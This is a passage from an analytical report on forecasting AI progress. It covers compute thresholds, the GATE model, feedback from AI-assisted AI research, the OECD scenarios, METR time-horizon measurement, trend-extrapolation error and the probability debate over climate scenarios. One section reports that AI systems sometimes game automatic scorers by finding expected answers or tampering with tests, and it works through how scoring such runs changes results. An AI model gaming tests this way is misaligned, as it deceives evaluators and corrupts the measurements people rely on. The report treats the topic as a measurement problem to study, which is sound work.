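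Suppose effective compute reaches 1.3 × 10³¹ at the start of 2030 and then grows by a factor of 13.5 (4.5 × 3) each year. It passes 10³³ in 2031, 10³⁶·⁵ in 2034 and 10⁴¹ in 2038. Because growth is so fast, a hundred-million-fold uncertainty about the compute requirement becomes an uncertainty of about seven years about when it is met. If the limits on money and power halve the growth rate, measured in factors of ten per year, effective compute passes 10³³ in 2033 and 10⁴¹ in 2047.

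Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, but effective compute in *GATE* uses 2025 as its base. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they improved by a factor of 243 over that period, so the equivalent requirement in 2025 units would be about 10³⁴·¹. The range includes this lower value, but the default doesn't quite match Cotra's estimate.

### Davidson's share of tasks

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model in which AI takes over tasks gradually as effective compute rises. Unlike a single threshold, the model describes the years before AI can do all tasks. Its "FLOP gap" measures how much more training compute AI needs for all tasks than for the first substantial share of them. If the gap is a factor of one million and effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5 each year, AI takes about five years to cross it.

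Davidson also let AI speed up the research and chip design behind its own progress, which shortens the time it takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. His median estimate for that period was about three years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. His central estimate of the compute required was still around 10³⁶ FLOP, so his model added detail about how AI reaches that threshold, but the threshold itself remained uncertain.

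### Carrying a measured capability forward

Analysts can also forecast from what existing models can do, without biological comparisons. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's time horizon. The group's model extrapolates the horizon as effective compute grows, until AI can do all of a leading developer's programming. It then estimates how quickly automated research would improve the next systems. The group published revised timelines in 2026.

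If the horizon is tied to effective compute instead of the calendar, its forecast doubling time lengthens when compute growth slows. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months while effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Each doubling then requires about 4.6 times as much effective compute. If compute growth falls to 5.5-fold a year, a doubling takes almost 11 months, whereas a straight line through past dates would still predict seven.

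The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a similar calculation. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates which imply that:

Gain in index points ≈ 6.5 × ln(growth factor of effective compute)

A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the score. The middle projection for 2030 has about 260,000 times as much effective compute as the largest run at the start of 2025, which adds 81 points. The relationship has been close to a straight line over many factors of ten, so extending it by a few years is reasonable. Forecasters don't have to guess the starting point, because it is measured, but they still have to decide which score corresponds to which real task.

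### How GATE works

*GATE* combines the share-of-tasks method with an economic model. It has three modules, for compute, automation and the economy, and they form a loop:

1. A planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research on hardware, research on software, and ordinary capital such as factories.
2. The chips and the research increase effective compute. The planner splits this between training models and running them.
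3. Training increases the share of tasks that AI can do. Running the models supplies "digital workers" for those tasks.
4. The digital workers increase output, so the planner has more to invest the following year.

The model assumes that the planner knows how automation will unfold and tries to maximise people's consumption over time. This simplification makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out competition between companies. Epoch AI warns that such a planner may invest more in research than real firms would, because firms capture only part of the benefit. Users can switch on a correction for this, and a second correction that makes the planner uncertain whether AI will ever be able to do every task.

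In the compute module, software efficiency S depends on research spending I:

Growth rate of S = constant × S^(−0.32) × I^0.14

Doubling research spending makes software efficiency grow only 10% faster, while each doubling of efficiency slows further growth by 20%, because the easier improvements have already been made. Research spending therefore has to rise almost fivefold each time efficiency doubles to keep growth constant. Hardware efficiency follows a similar equation, with weaker diminishing returns. Hardware improvements help only when somebody buys new chips, whereas software improvements also apply to every existing chip. Both kinds of progress slow as they approach a ceiling.

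Buying chips quickly also raises their cost. With the default settings, buying chips equal to half the existing stock within a year costs 3.75 times the normal price per unit, and buying chips equal to the whole stock costs ten times the normal price. If chip capacity has been growing 3.3 times a year, the formula implies a cost of about 21 times the normal price, including replacements for the 30% of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The default settings may therefore understate how fast manufacturers can expand, though chip makers' large profits suggest that rapid growth does raise prices.

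The automation module treats all the work in the economy as a line of tasks from easiest to hardest. AI can do 10% of them at the start. Nothing changes until effective compute reaches a lower threshold, C₁. From there the share rises evenly with each factor of ten, until AI can do everything at C₂:

Share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₁) / (log C₂ − log C₁)

C₂ defaults to Cotra's figure of 10³⁶·⁵, and C₁ works out at about 10³⁰·⁶. Under the middle projection for 2030, 1.3 × 10³¹, AI could do 18% of tasks.

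Letting a model compute for longer can partly make up for a smaller training run. In the default settings, a hundredfold increase in running compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit of 100,000 times more running compute. At that limit, the 2030 model could do 56% of tasks, though the hardest of them would take 100,000 times more compute to run than they would with a model big enough to do them easily.

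The number of digital workers depends on how much computation each one needs. This ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest, based on a loose comparison with the human brain. If the planner devoted 10²⁸ FLOP a year to a single task, it would get ten trillion workers for the easiest but only 10,000 for the hardest. AI may therefore be able to do a job before there is enough computation for it to do much of that work.

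As in software development, weak links limit output in the economic module. With the default settings, if AI supplies unlimited labour for half of all tasks and people and capital do not move between tasks, output only doubles. If AI does so for 90% of tasks, output rises tenfold. If all displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, the increases are about 3-fold and 45-fold. In practice, workers' mobility would fall somewhere between these two cases, but the model has no setting for that yet.

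### Which parameters drive the results

According to *GATE*, the FLOP gap is the main control on the speed of automation. The compute needed for full automation mostly determines when it happens. Holding the 2030 projection fixed and changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on them:

| Assumption changed | Share of tasks AI could do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Full automation needs 10³³ FLOP | 58% |
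| Full automation needs 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| Small FLOP gap (0.4 of the remaining distance) | 10% |
| Large FLOP gap (0.8 of the remaining distance) | 44% |
| Algorithms improve 10 times a year | 58% |
| Maximum running compute | 56% |

The "remaining distance" is the number of factors of ten between the largest run in 2025 and full automation, and the default gap is 0.55 of that distance. A small gap gives a lower share in 2030 but a much steeper rise later. All the altered values except the rate of algorithmic progress are within the model's own ranges or defaults. Under two of the altered assumptions, AI has taken over no new tasks by 2030, while under three others it can do more than half.

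The model is still useful for comparing policies, since users can cap the size of training runs or subsidise research and see the effects. But its output for any one year mainly restates the thresholds. Epoch AI itself says there is only weak evidence for the FLOP gap. The paper's tables and text also give different values for several defaults. For example, the ceiling on software efficiency is 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another.

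Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the core assumptions of compute-based models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as researchers already do with climate and economic models. Given these results, the automation thresholds seem a good place to start.

### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

In *GATE*, the input to research is money, whoever or whatever does the work. More capable AI therefore speeds up AI research only by making the economy richer. Cunningham and colleagues examine the more direct loop, in which better models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models. Its strength is the product of three effects:

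Loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, feedback helps, but progress eventually slows unless developers keep adding people and chips.

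They estimate the three effects like this:

- Return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so it is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
- The effect of algorithms on capability is 6.5, from the relationship between effective compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The effect of capability on research effort is the least certain. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5). A rough calculation from reports by AI engineers gives about 9% since coding agents came into use.

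The loop strength is then about 0.6, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration but not negligible. If it stayed there, a permanent 10% increase in research effort from outside the loop would eventually make algorithms about 26% more efficient than they would otherwise be. Without the feedback, the gain would be 10%.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 10-fold a year, as estimated for all stages of training, and everything else is unchanged, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is also growing 10-fold a year, the threshold returns to 15%.

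The 9% also rests on weak evidence. By people's own estimates, AI made technical workers in a METR survey 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported about 4 times for one of its models. In a note from METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call an earlier version of the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper adds that the effect seems to be increasing. The result therefore offers little reassurance about 2028.

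Even a loop strength above 1 might not last. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency only about doubles, and further progress has to come from the part that AI hasn't improved. An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at optimising code, where a computer can check the answer, without improving nearly as much at medicine or management.

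Outside the formal models, people disagree about how much of the gain is lost each time AI is used to improve AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that AI is already speeding up the company's development work, and that a system able to design its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions expect. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to AI development, but argues that adding more agents and compute brings more repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. In the formula, capability would then have a declining effect on research effort. Developers could test this by publishing how much progress each increase in AI labour brings.

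### The OECD's four levels of progress

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of capability but gives no equation linking compute to any of them.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with frequent reliability problems | Write detailed prompts, supply context and check the results |
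| Progress slows | Clearly defined tasks that take hours or days, including work on a computer | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take up to a month | Set the overall direction and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and revise broad goals as circumstances change | Work with the AI where necessary |

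The team reviewed research, interviewed experts and used standard foresight methods, such as listing the main drivers of change. It supplemented these methods by extending past trends to make the scenarios more concrete. The evidence runs to October 2025, and the team assigned no probabilities.

Each scenario has scores from 1 to 5 on nine indicators:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
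- creativity
- metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- physical manipulation
- robotic intelligence

The baseline scores describe AI in late 2024. Eight variants use different combinations of scores. For example, "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI" are versions of continued progress, and "Socially-Limited AI" is a version of slower progress.

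Some evidence for rapid progress comes from a test of precisely specified tasks in 44 occupations, where expert graders judged the best AI output equal to or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time. However, Hobbs and colleagues list weaknesses in learning on the job, solving unfamiliar problems and working in the physical world. They also report that researchers disagree about whether models mainly memorise and recombine their training data. If so, more compute might soon bring much smaller gains. Other researchers point to evidence that models do at least some reasoning.

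The paper concludes that nobody can yet rule out any of the four scenarios, and the experts consulted for it agreed. That conclusion is defensible given the evidence from 2025, but it doesn't make the scenarios equally likely. AI also continued to progress while the paper was being prepared, so a stall beginning today would leave AI more capable than a stall in October 2025. Anyone testing a policy against a scenario should first update its starting point.

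### What conversion loses

An analyst loses information when converting the OECD's descriptions into inputs for an economic model, or turning a model's output into a description that a hospital manager can use.

The result that AI can do 56% of tasks doesn't specify which tasks. Tasks in *GATE* differ only in how hard they are to automate, so the model can't represent the difference between AI that forgets what it learned yesterday and AI that can't deal with people. A bank might manage well with the first, but a care home might not manage with either. An analyst writing a description from this result has to judge which abilities the AI has and which it lacks, so two analysts could easily describe very different worlds using the same figure.

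The most obvious way to turn a scenario's wording into numbers is through task length. A month of work is about 167 hours. The Government Office for Science put the best time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours by mid-2030 takes 3.8 doublings, or one every 14 months. That is half the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, so "Progress continues" seems to describe a slowdown. At the earlier rate, the horizon would be around 2,000 hours by mid-2030, or about a year of full-time work.

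The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 12 hours refer to software tasks at a 50% success rate, while the OECD's scenario covers professional work much more broadly. The OECD's chart of the four scenarios uses software tasks at an 80% success rate, where horizons are shorter. The scenario's description includes neither a success rate nor a threshold for how many kinds of work count as "many", so the analyst has to choose both. These choices can change the doubling time by a factor of two.

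The description also covers a single year. A model that reaches month-long tasks in 2027 and then stops improving fits it about as well as one that reaches them in late 2030, but the first gives attackers three more years with strong tools.

Like the UK's take-off level, the OECD's descriptions include assumptions about deployment. In "Progress slows", people review important decisions, but an equation for effective compute has no term for human review. An analyst who extracts only the capability level should record the human review in the deployment storyline. Otherwise, a later user may combine the same level with fully autonomous agents and believe that the combination comes from the OECD.

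## What past trends can and cannot support

Forecasters have extrapolated the cost and performance of technologies for decades, and the method has worked fairly well where records are long. But records of AI capability are short. METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019, and its period of fastest growth covers only about two years. A forecaster who extends the series to 2030 must also assume that a test of programming skill will keep measuring the same thing as AI systems improve.

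### Testing Moore's law on 53 technologies

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested a general version of this rule, in which the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 products, including solar panels, hard drives, polyester and beer, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant fall in cost. For each product, they picked a past date, used only the few years of data before it to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

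Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average change per year) and n is a random shock with a typical size K. The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average rate of the last m yearly changes. In a model with a fixed trend line, a bad year has no lasting effect, because costs return to the line. In a random walk every shock shifts all later costs, so forecast errors accumulate. After t years their variance is:

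Variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

The t term comes from future shocks. The t²/m term comes from estimating the drift from only m changes, because any error in that yearly rate accumulates over the forecast. Forecasters also have to estimate K from the same few years, which multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3).

The forecast errors for very different products and horizons followed roughly the same distribution after a correction for shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next. Forecasters can therefore put a realistic error bar on a trend even if they know nothing about the technology behind it. Farmer and Lafond gave about a 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Experts did considerably worse on American nuclear power, where their cost forecasts stayed too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

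The test makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it would be in real life. Farmer and Lafond used each product's full record to decide whether its cost was falling, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. They dropped 13 products, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data.

Agreement between two extrapolation methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wright's law predicts costs from cumulative production, while Moore's law predicts them from the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

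### Why short series fail quickly

The formula shows how much a long record helps. This table assumes K = 0.3, which is typical of the computer hardware in Farmer and Lafond's data, and ignores the correction for persistent shocks. A range of 5 means 95% of outcomes should fall between one fifth and five times the forecast.

| Years ahead | t + t²/m with m = 6 | t + t²/m with m = 30 | 95% range with m = 6 | 95% range with m = 30 |
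|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 54 | 9.4 |

A forecast based on six annual changes is nearly as good as one based on thirty when it looks one year ahead, but at ten years its range covers almost any outcome. Error in the estimated drift outweighs future shocks after six years with six changes, and after thirty years with thirty.

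Measuring more often doesn't improve the drift estimate. That estimate is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last values in the series, so it improves only as the series gets longer. Even if AI companies release twenty models in two years, the estimate still rests on two years of progress. The extra models do help forecasters judge how noisy the series is.

AI capability may also be noisier than hardware costs. Farmer and Lafond found that products which improved faster had larger shocks, with K at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in logarithms. DNA sequencing improved fastest in their data, becoming about 2.3 times cheaper each year. Time horizons have grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year since 2019. The same relationship would put their K near 1, making a typical yearly surprise a factor of 2.7. This is probably too pessimistic, since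 the relationship describes costs and METR calls its own series up to early 2025 smooth. But nobody has a long enough record to show that K is much smaller.

### How METR turns test results into hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method behind the time horizon:

1. Collect tasks. The original set had 170, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.
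2. Time people on them. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if there are none.
3. Let each AI system try each task about eight times, and mark every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to task length.
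5. Plot each system's 50% point against its release date on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic function, which can be written as:

Success rate = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

L is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If L equals h, the success rate is 50% whatever β is. If h is 320 minutes and β is 1, the system should succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 80 minutes, and at 20% of those that take 21 hours. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real systems were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

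Their straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. They trust the slope more than any single system's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every system's result and leave the slope largely unchanged.

### One starting point and three doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured recent models again on a larger set of 228 tasks. It gives three doubling times, depending on where the line begins. All three can start from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a horizon of 320 minutes:

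| Line begins in | Doubling time (days) | Doublings in three years | Horizon in late 2028 (hours) | Horizon reaches one month of work (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 5.6 | 255 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 8.4 | 1,800 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 12.4 | 28,000 | February 2027 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the results are about 1.5 months, 11 months and 14 years of human work. The highest is 110 times the lowest, although every row uses the same measurement and formula.

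Choosing a starting year sets m in Farmer and Lafond's formula. A trend line fitted from 2019 uses the longest record, but if AI progress sped up in 2024, it averages a slower period with a faster one. A line fitted from 2024 describes only the recent pace and uses very little data. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues said they had low confidence in the trend since 2024 because it relied on seven models.

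The dates in the last column differ by only about a year and a half. For a ministry that needs better hospital software before attackers get such tools, this is much more useful than the 110-fold range. But the trends give the ministry very little guidance if it has to know how strong the tools will be in late 2028.

### Sampling error and the shortage of long tasks

METR's interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. On the slowest trend, that range turns the late-2028 projection of 255 hours into a range of 135 to 580 hours. Uncertainty in the growth rate matters more, because METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which alone gives three-year projections ranging from about 600 to 6,500 hours.

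These intervals are wide mainly because METR has few hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 tasks fell in that range. A model that happened to be good at a few of them could appear to jump ahead.

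The trend also changed when METR changed its set of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones and a slightly different selection of models. Time horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Starting from a time horizon of 320 minutes, three years of growth would lead to about 530 hours at the old rate and 1,800 hours at the new one. METR considers the new set an improvement, but says that its tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

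Analysts don't always account for uncertainty about METR's tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one trend line from 2019 and another from 2023, then draws 10,000 random samples of models to see how much each line moves. The paper states that the resulting bands reflect variation across models but not uncertainty about the tasks. It also follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons above 16 hours. The rule is sensible for individual estimates, but leaving out the models with the longest horizons may make the fitted trend too slow.

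A scenario set can represent sampling error with low and high versions of the same trajectory, without needing a separate scenario. Including more long tasks in the sample would bring the two versions closer together.

### Corrections and choices of method

In March 2026 METR found that its curve-fitting software mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction. If the full 20% applied, the three results for late 2028 would fall to about 200, 1,400 and 23,000 hours, equivalent to a delay of one to two months.

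Several other choices are less clearly right or wrong:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has made public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

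Failures on very easy tasks can lengthen a model's estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which a fitted logistic curve predicts 50% success. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few, the fit flattens and the 50% point moves towards longer tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

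Including public tasks could change how the whole trend is read. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, when the three doubling times would have predicted horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, above even the fastest trend, but 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone, close to the slowest. Most of the gap comes from a few public tasks in optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply very good at this kind of work.

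Errors in the human times are a more serious concern, because they affect long tasks most. METR estimates that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it toward the top of the range. Only the newest models can complete these tasks, so the errors raise the recent end of the trend but not the early part. This could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2025.

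METR reports that most reasonable alternatives lower its recent estimates but leave them inside the published intervals. A 30% cut equals about half a doubling, which takes between six weeks and three and a half months. This is small for a forecast of 2030, and a framework can accommodate it if users can replace the starting value without rewriting the storyline.

### When an AI system games the test

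An AI system can satisfy an automatic scorer without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer or tampering with the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how software and human reviewers search for runs in which this happened and change the scores of those runs. METR also removed or repaired some tasks for the 2026 set, partly because they were easy to exploit.

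The scoring rule matters most near the limit of what a model can do. Suppose a model attempts 31 tasks of 12 hours each. It solves 12 honestly, cheats on 4 and fails 15. With β = 1, the time horizon is the task length multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures:

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Successes : failures | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 16 : 15 | 12.8 hours |
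| Leave out | 12 : 15 | 9.6 hours |
| Count as failures | 12 : 19 | 7.6 hours |

The figures are invented, but a gap of this size is as large as the effect of several of the method choices above. The right scoring rule depends on what the analyst wants to know. An employer should count a faked result as a failure because it is of no use. A ministry worried about hacking should perhaps worry more about a model that breaks into the scorer, because doing so takes some of the skills the ministry is trying to assess. A trajectory should therefore be published with its scoring rule, and preferably with the share of runs that reviewers marked as cheating.

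### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. They found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones.

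On a small sample of METR's own software problems, contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a horizon of 320 minutes would correspond to 18 to 64 minutes of work by someone who knows the project.

Time horizons also differ widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer. If these shorter horizons grow at the same rate as software horizons, the lag is about 3 to 3.6 years at the long-run doubling time, but only 1.3 to 1.6 years at the fastest.

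Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph relies on contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers. This is a strong reason not to read five hours on the graph as five hours of an engineer's job. It is a weaker reason to doubt the trend, because a bias that stays constant multiplies every point by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR's Thomas Kwa likewise says the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any model's exact time horizon.

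A constant bias is also an assumption, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph.

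Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They calculated an ability score for each system, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's line thus seems to track real differences in ability, but its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable. The data include no tasks longer than 30 hours, and beyond that point the relationship between human time and difficulty could again become flatter or steeper. The three-year extrapolation reaches 28,000 hours, about 14 years of work, by continuing the doublings, but nobody has defined a task that long or tested an AI system on one.

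Because of this kind of measurement error, forecasters should label each trajectory in a scenario set with the field, the success rate and the people whose task times define the scale. Analysts studying office work should also apply a discount for messy tasks and state how large it is.

### Running out of hard questions

METR's current tasks are close to saturation, and METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian note that the graph ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. In the comments on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone who appears to be on METR's staff concedes that the tasks could not accurately measure even Opus 4.6.

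The data published up to the spring agree closely with the January fit. The writer Dror Poleg reports doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's results file for 26 models. Starting from Opus 4.5, the fastest of the three trends passes 16 hours in April 2026, the middle one in June and the slowest around the start of October. METR's current tasks can therefore no longer show which trend the best models are following.

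Sarma and colleagues note that benchmarks also degrade when test questions end up in training data, because a model can then score well from memory. They recommend benchmarks with new questions every month, and private test sets kept outside the leading laboratories. Long tasks make this expensive because skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each one. High reliability is also expensive to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its entire current set.

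### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index copes better with saturation because it can rely on harder benchmarks as models near the maximum score on older ones. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that its scores are harder to interpret than hours of human work.

Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has held steady so far. At 14 points a year, the score would rise 42 points in three years, compared with about 24 at the earlier pace.

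The index looks steadier than the time horizon partly because its scale is logarithmic. A difference of 18 points therefore isn't directly comparable to a 110-fold range of time horizons. At about 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, 18 points correspond to roughly 16 times as much effective compute. Measured in doublings of the time horizon per year, METR's fastest rate is 2.2 times its slowest, which isn't very different from Epoch AI's ratio of 1.9.

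Both series point to faster progress since 2024, so METR's choice of tasks is unlikely to explain all of the change. But the series aren't fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and rely mostly on questions that a computer can mark. As with Moore's and Wright's laws, both may well be wrong at the same time, and both could overstate progress in work that is harder to check.

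### When the trend itself changes

Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would reach a horizon of one month of work. Their 80% interval was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. They said it left out most of their uncertainty, which was about future changes to the trend and whether the results apply to real work. More tasks and better statistics would narrow the interval but would not reduce those uncertainties.

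Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, may explain the faster pace since 2024. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. A company can raise that share quickly while it is small, but after that it can expand the training only as fast as its total compute grows.

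The forecast depends heavily on when such a slowdown begins. If the horizon doubled every 88.6 days for one year after Opus 4.5 and every 196.5 days after that, it would reach about 1,200 hours in late 2028. If the faster pace lasted two years, it would reach about 5,900 hours. Each additional year at the faster pace instead of the slower one multiplies the result by almost five.

Progress could also speed up further. METR notes an argument that an AI system with fully general abilities would have an infinite time horizon, and that growth in the time horizon must therefore eventually become faster than exponential. There is very little data on when or how sharply this would happen. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

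Past data can't show which growth curve is right. METR says an exponential fits the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the data don't discriminate well between growth curves. Both could be right, because METR rejected two particular shapes, and many others fit the observed years almost equally well but diverge later. For example, a mild acceleration would be hard to distinguish from a noisy exponential over six years, but could bring a given capability many years sooner.

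A scenario set needs separate trajectories to represent a change of pace, each with a date and a reason for the change, because wider error bars around one trend hide the cause. For the ministry's question about cyberattacks, a reasonable minimum would be one trajectory at the long-run pace, one that stays on the fast pace until chips or money run short, and one in which automated research speeds progress up again. While it waits for longer tests, a department could then track the causes directly, for example by following the share of compute that goes into reinforcement learning.

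## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A ministry that receives three AI capability trajectories with different rates of progress will probably ask which is most likely. Most organisations that publish AI scenarios decline to say. Climate researchers argued in 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to their own scenarios, and never fully settled the question.

### The dispute over the emissions scenarios

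The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) gave none of its scenarios a probability. The IPCC then used these scenarios to project between 1.4 and 5.8 °C of warming by 2100. The top of the range had previously been 3.5 °C, and nobody said how likely 5.8 °C was.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that May in *Nature*, in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001). He argued that policy analysts can't judge how serious a projected impact is without knowing its probability, and that they would work out implicit odds for themselves if the experts supplied none. He had urged the SRES team, without success, to provide subjective estimates for less expert users. Two months later, two members of that team replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not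 try to guess the most likely one.

Schneider's prediction about users came true that same July. Wigley and Raper (2001) needed probabilities to calculate a range of warming, so they assumed that their 35 emissions scenarios were equally likely. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), this gave them a range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C, while Reilly and colleagues, using a different method, put the 90% range at 1.1 to 4.5 °C.

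If all scenarios are given equal probability, the odds of each outcome depend on how many scenarios describe it. A reader who weights the UK's five AI scenarios equally gets a 40% chance of a slowdown, 40% for continued progress and 20% for take-off, but only because the UK team wrote two scenarios for each of the first two trajectories and one for the third.

### Why leave them out

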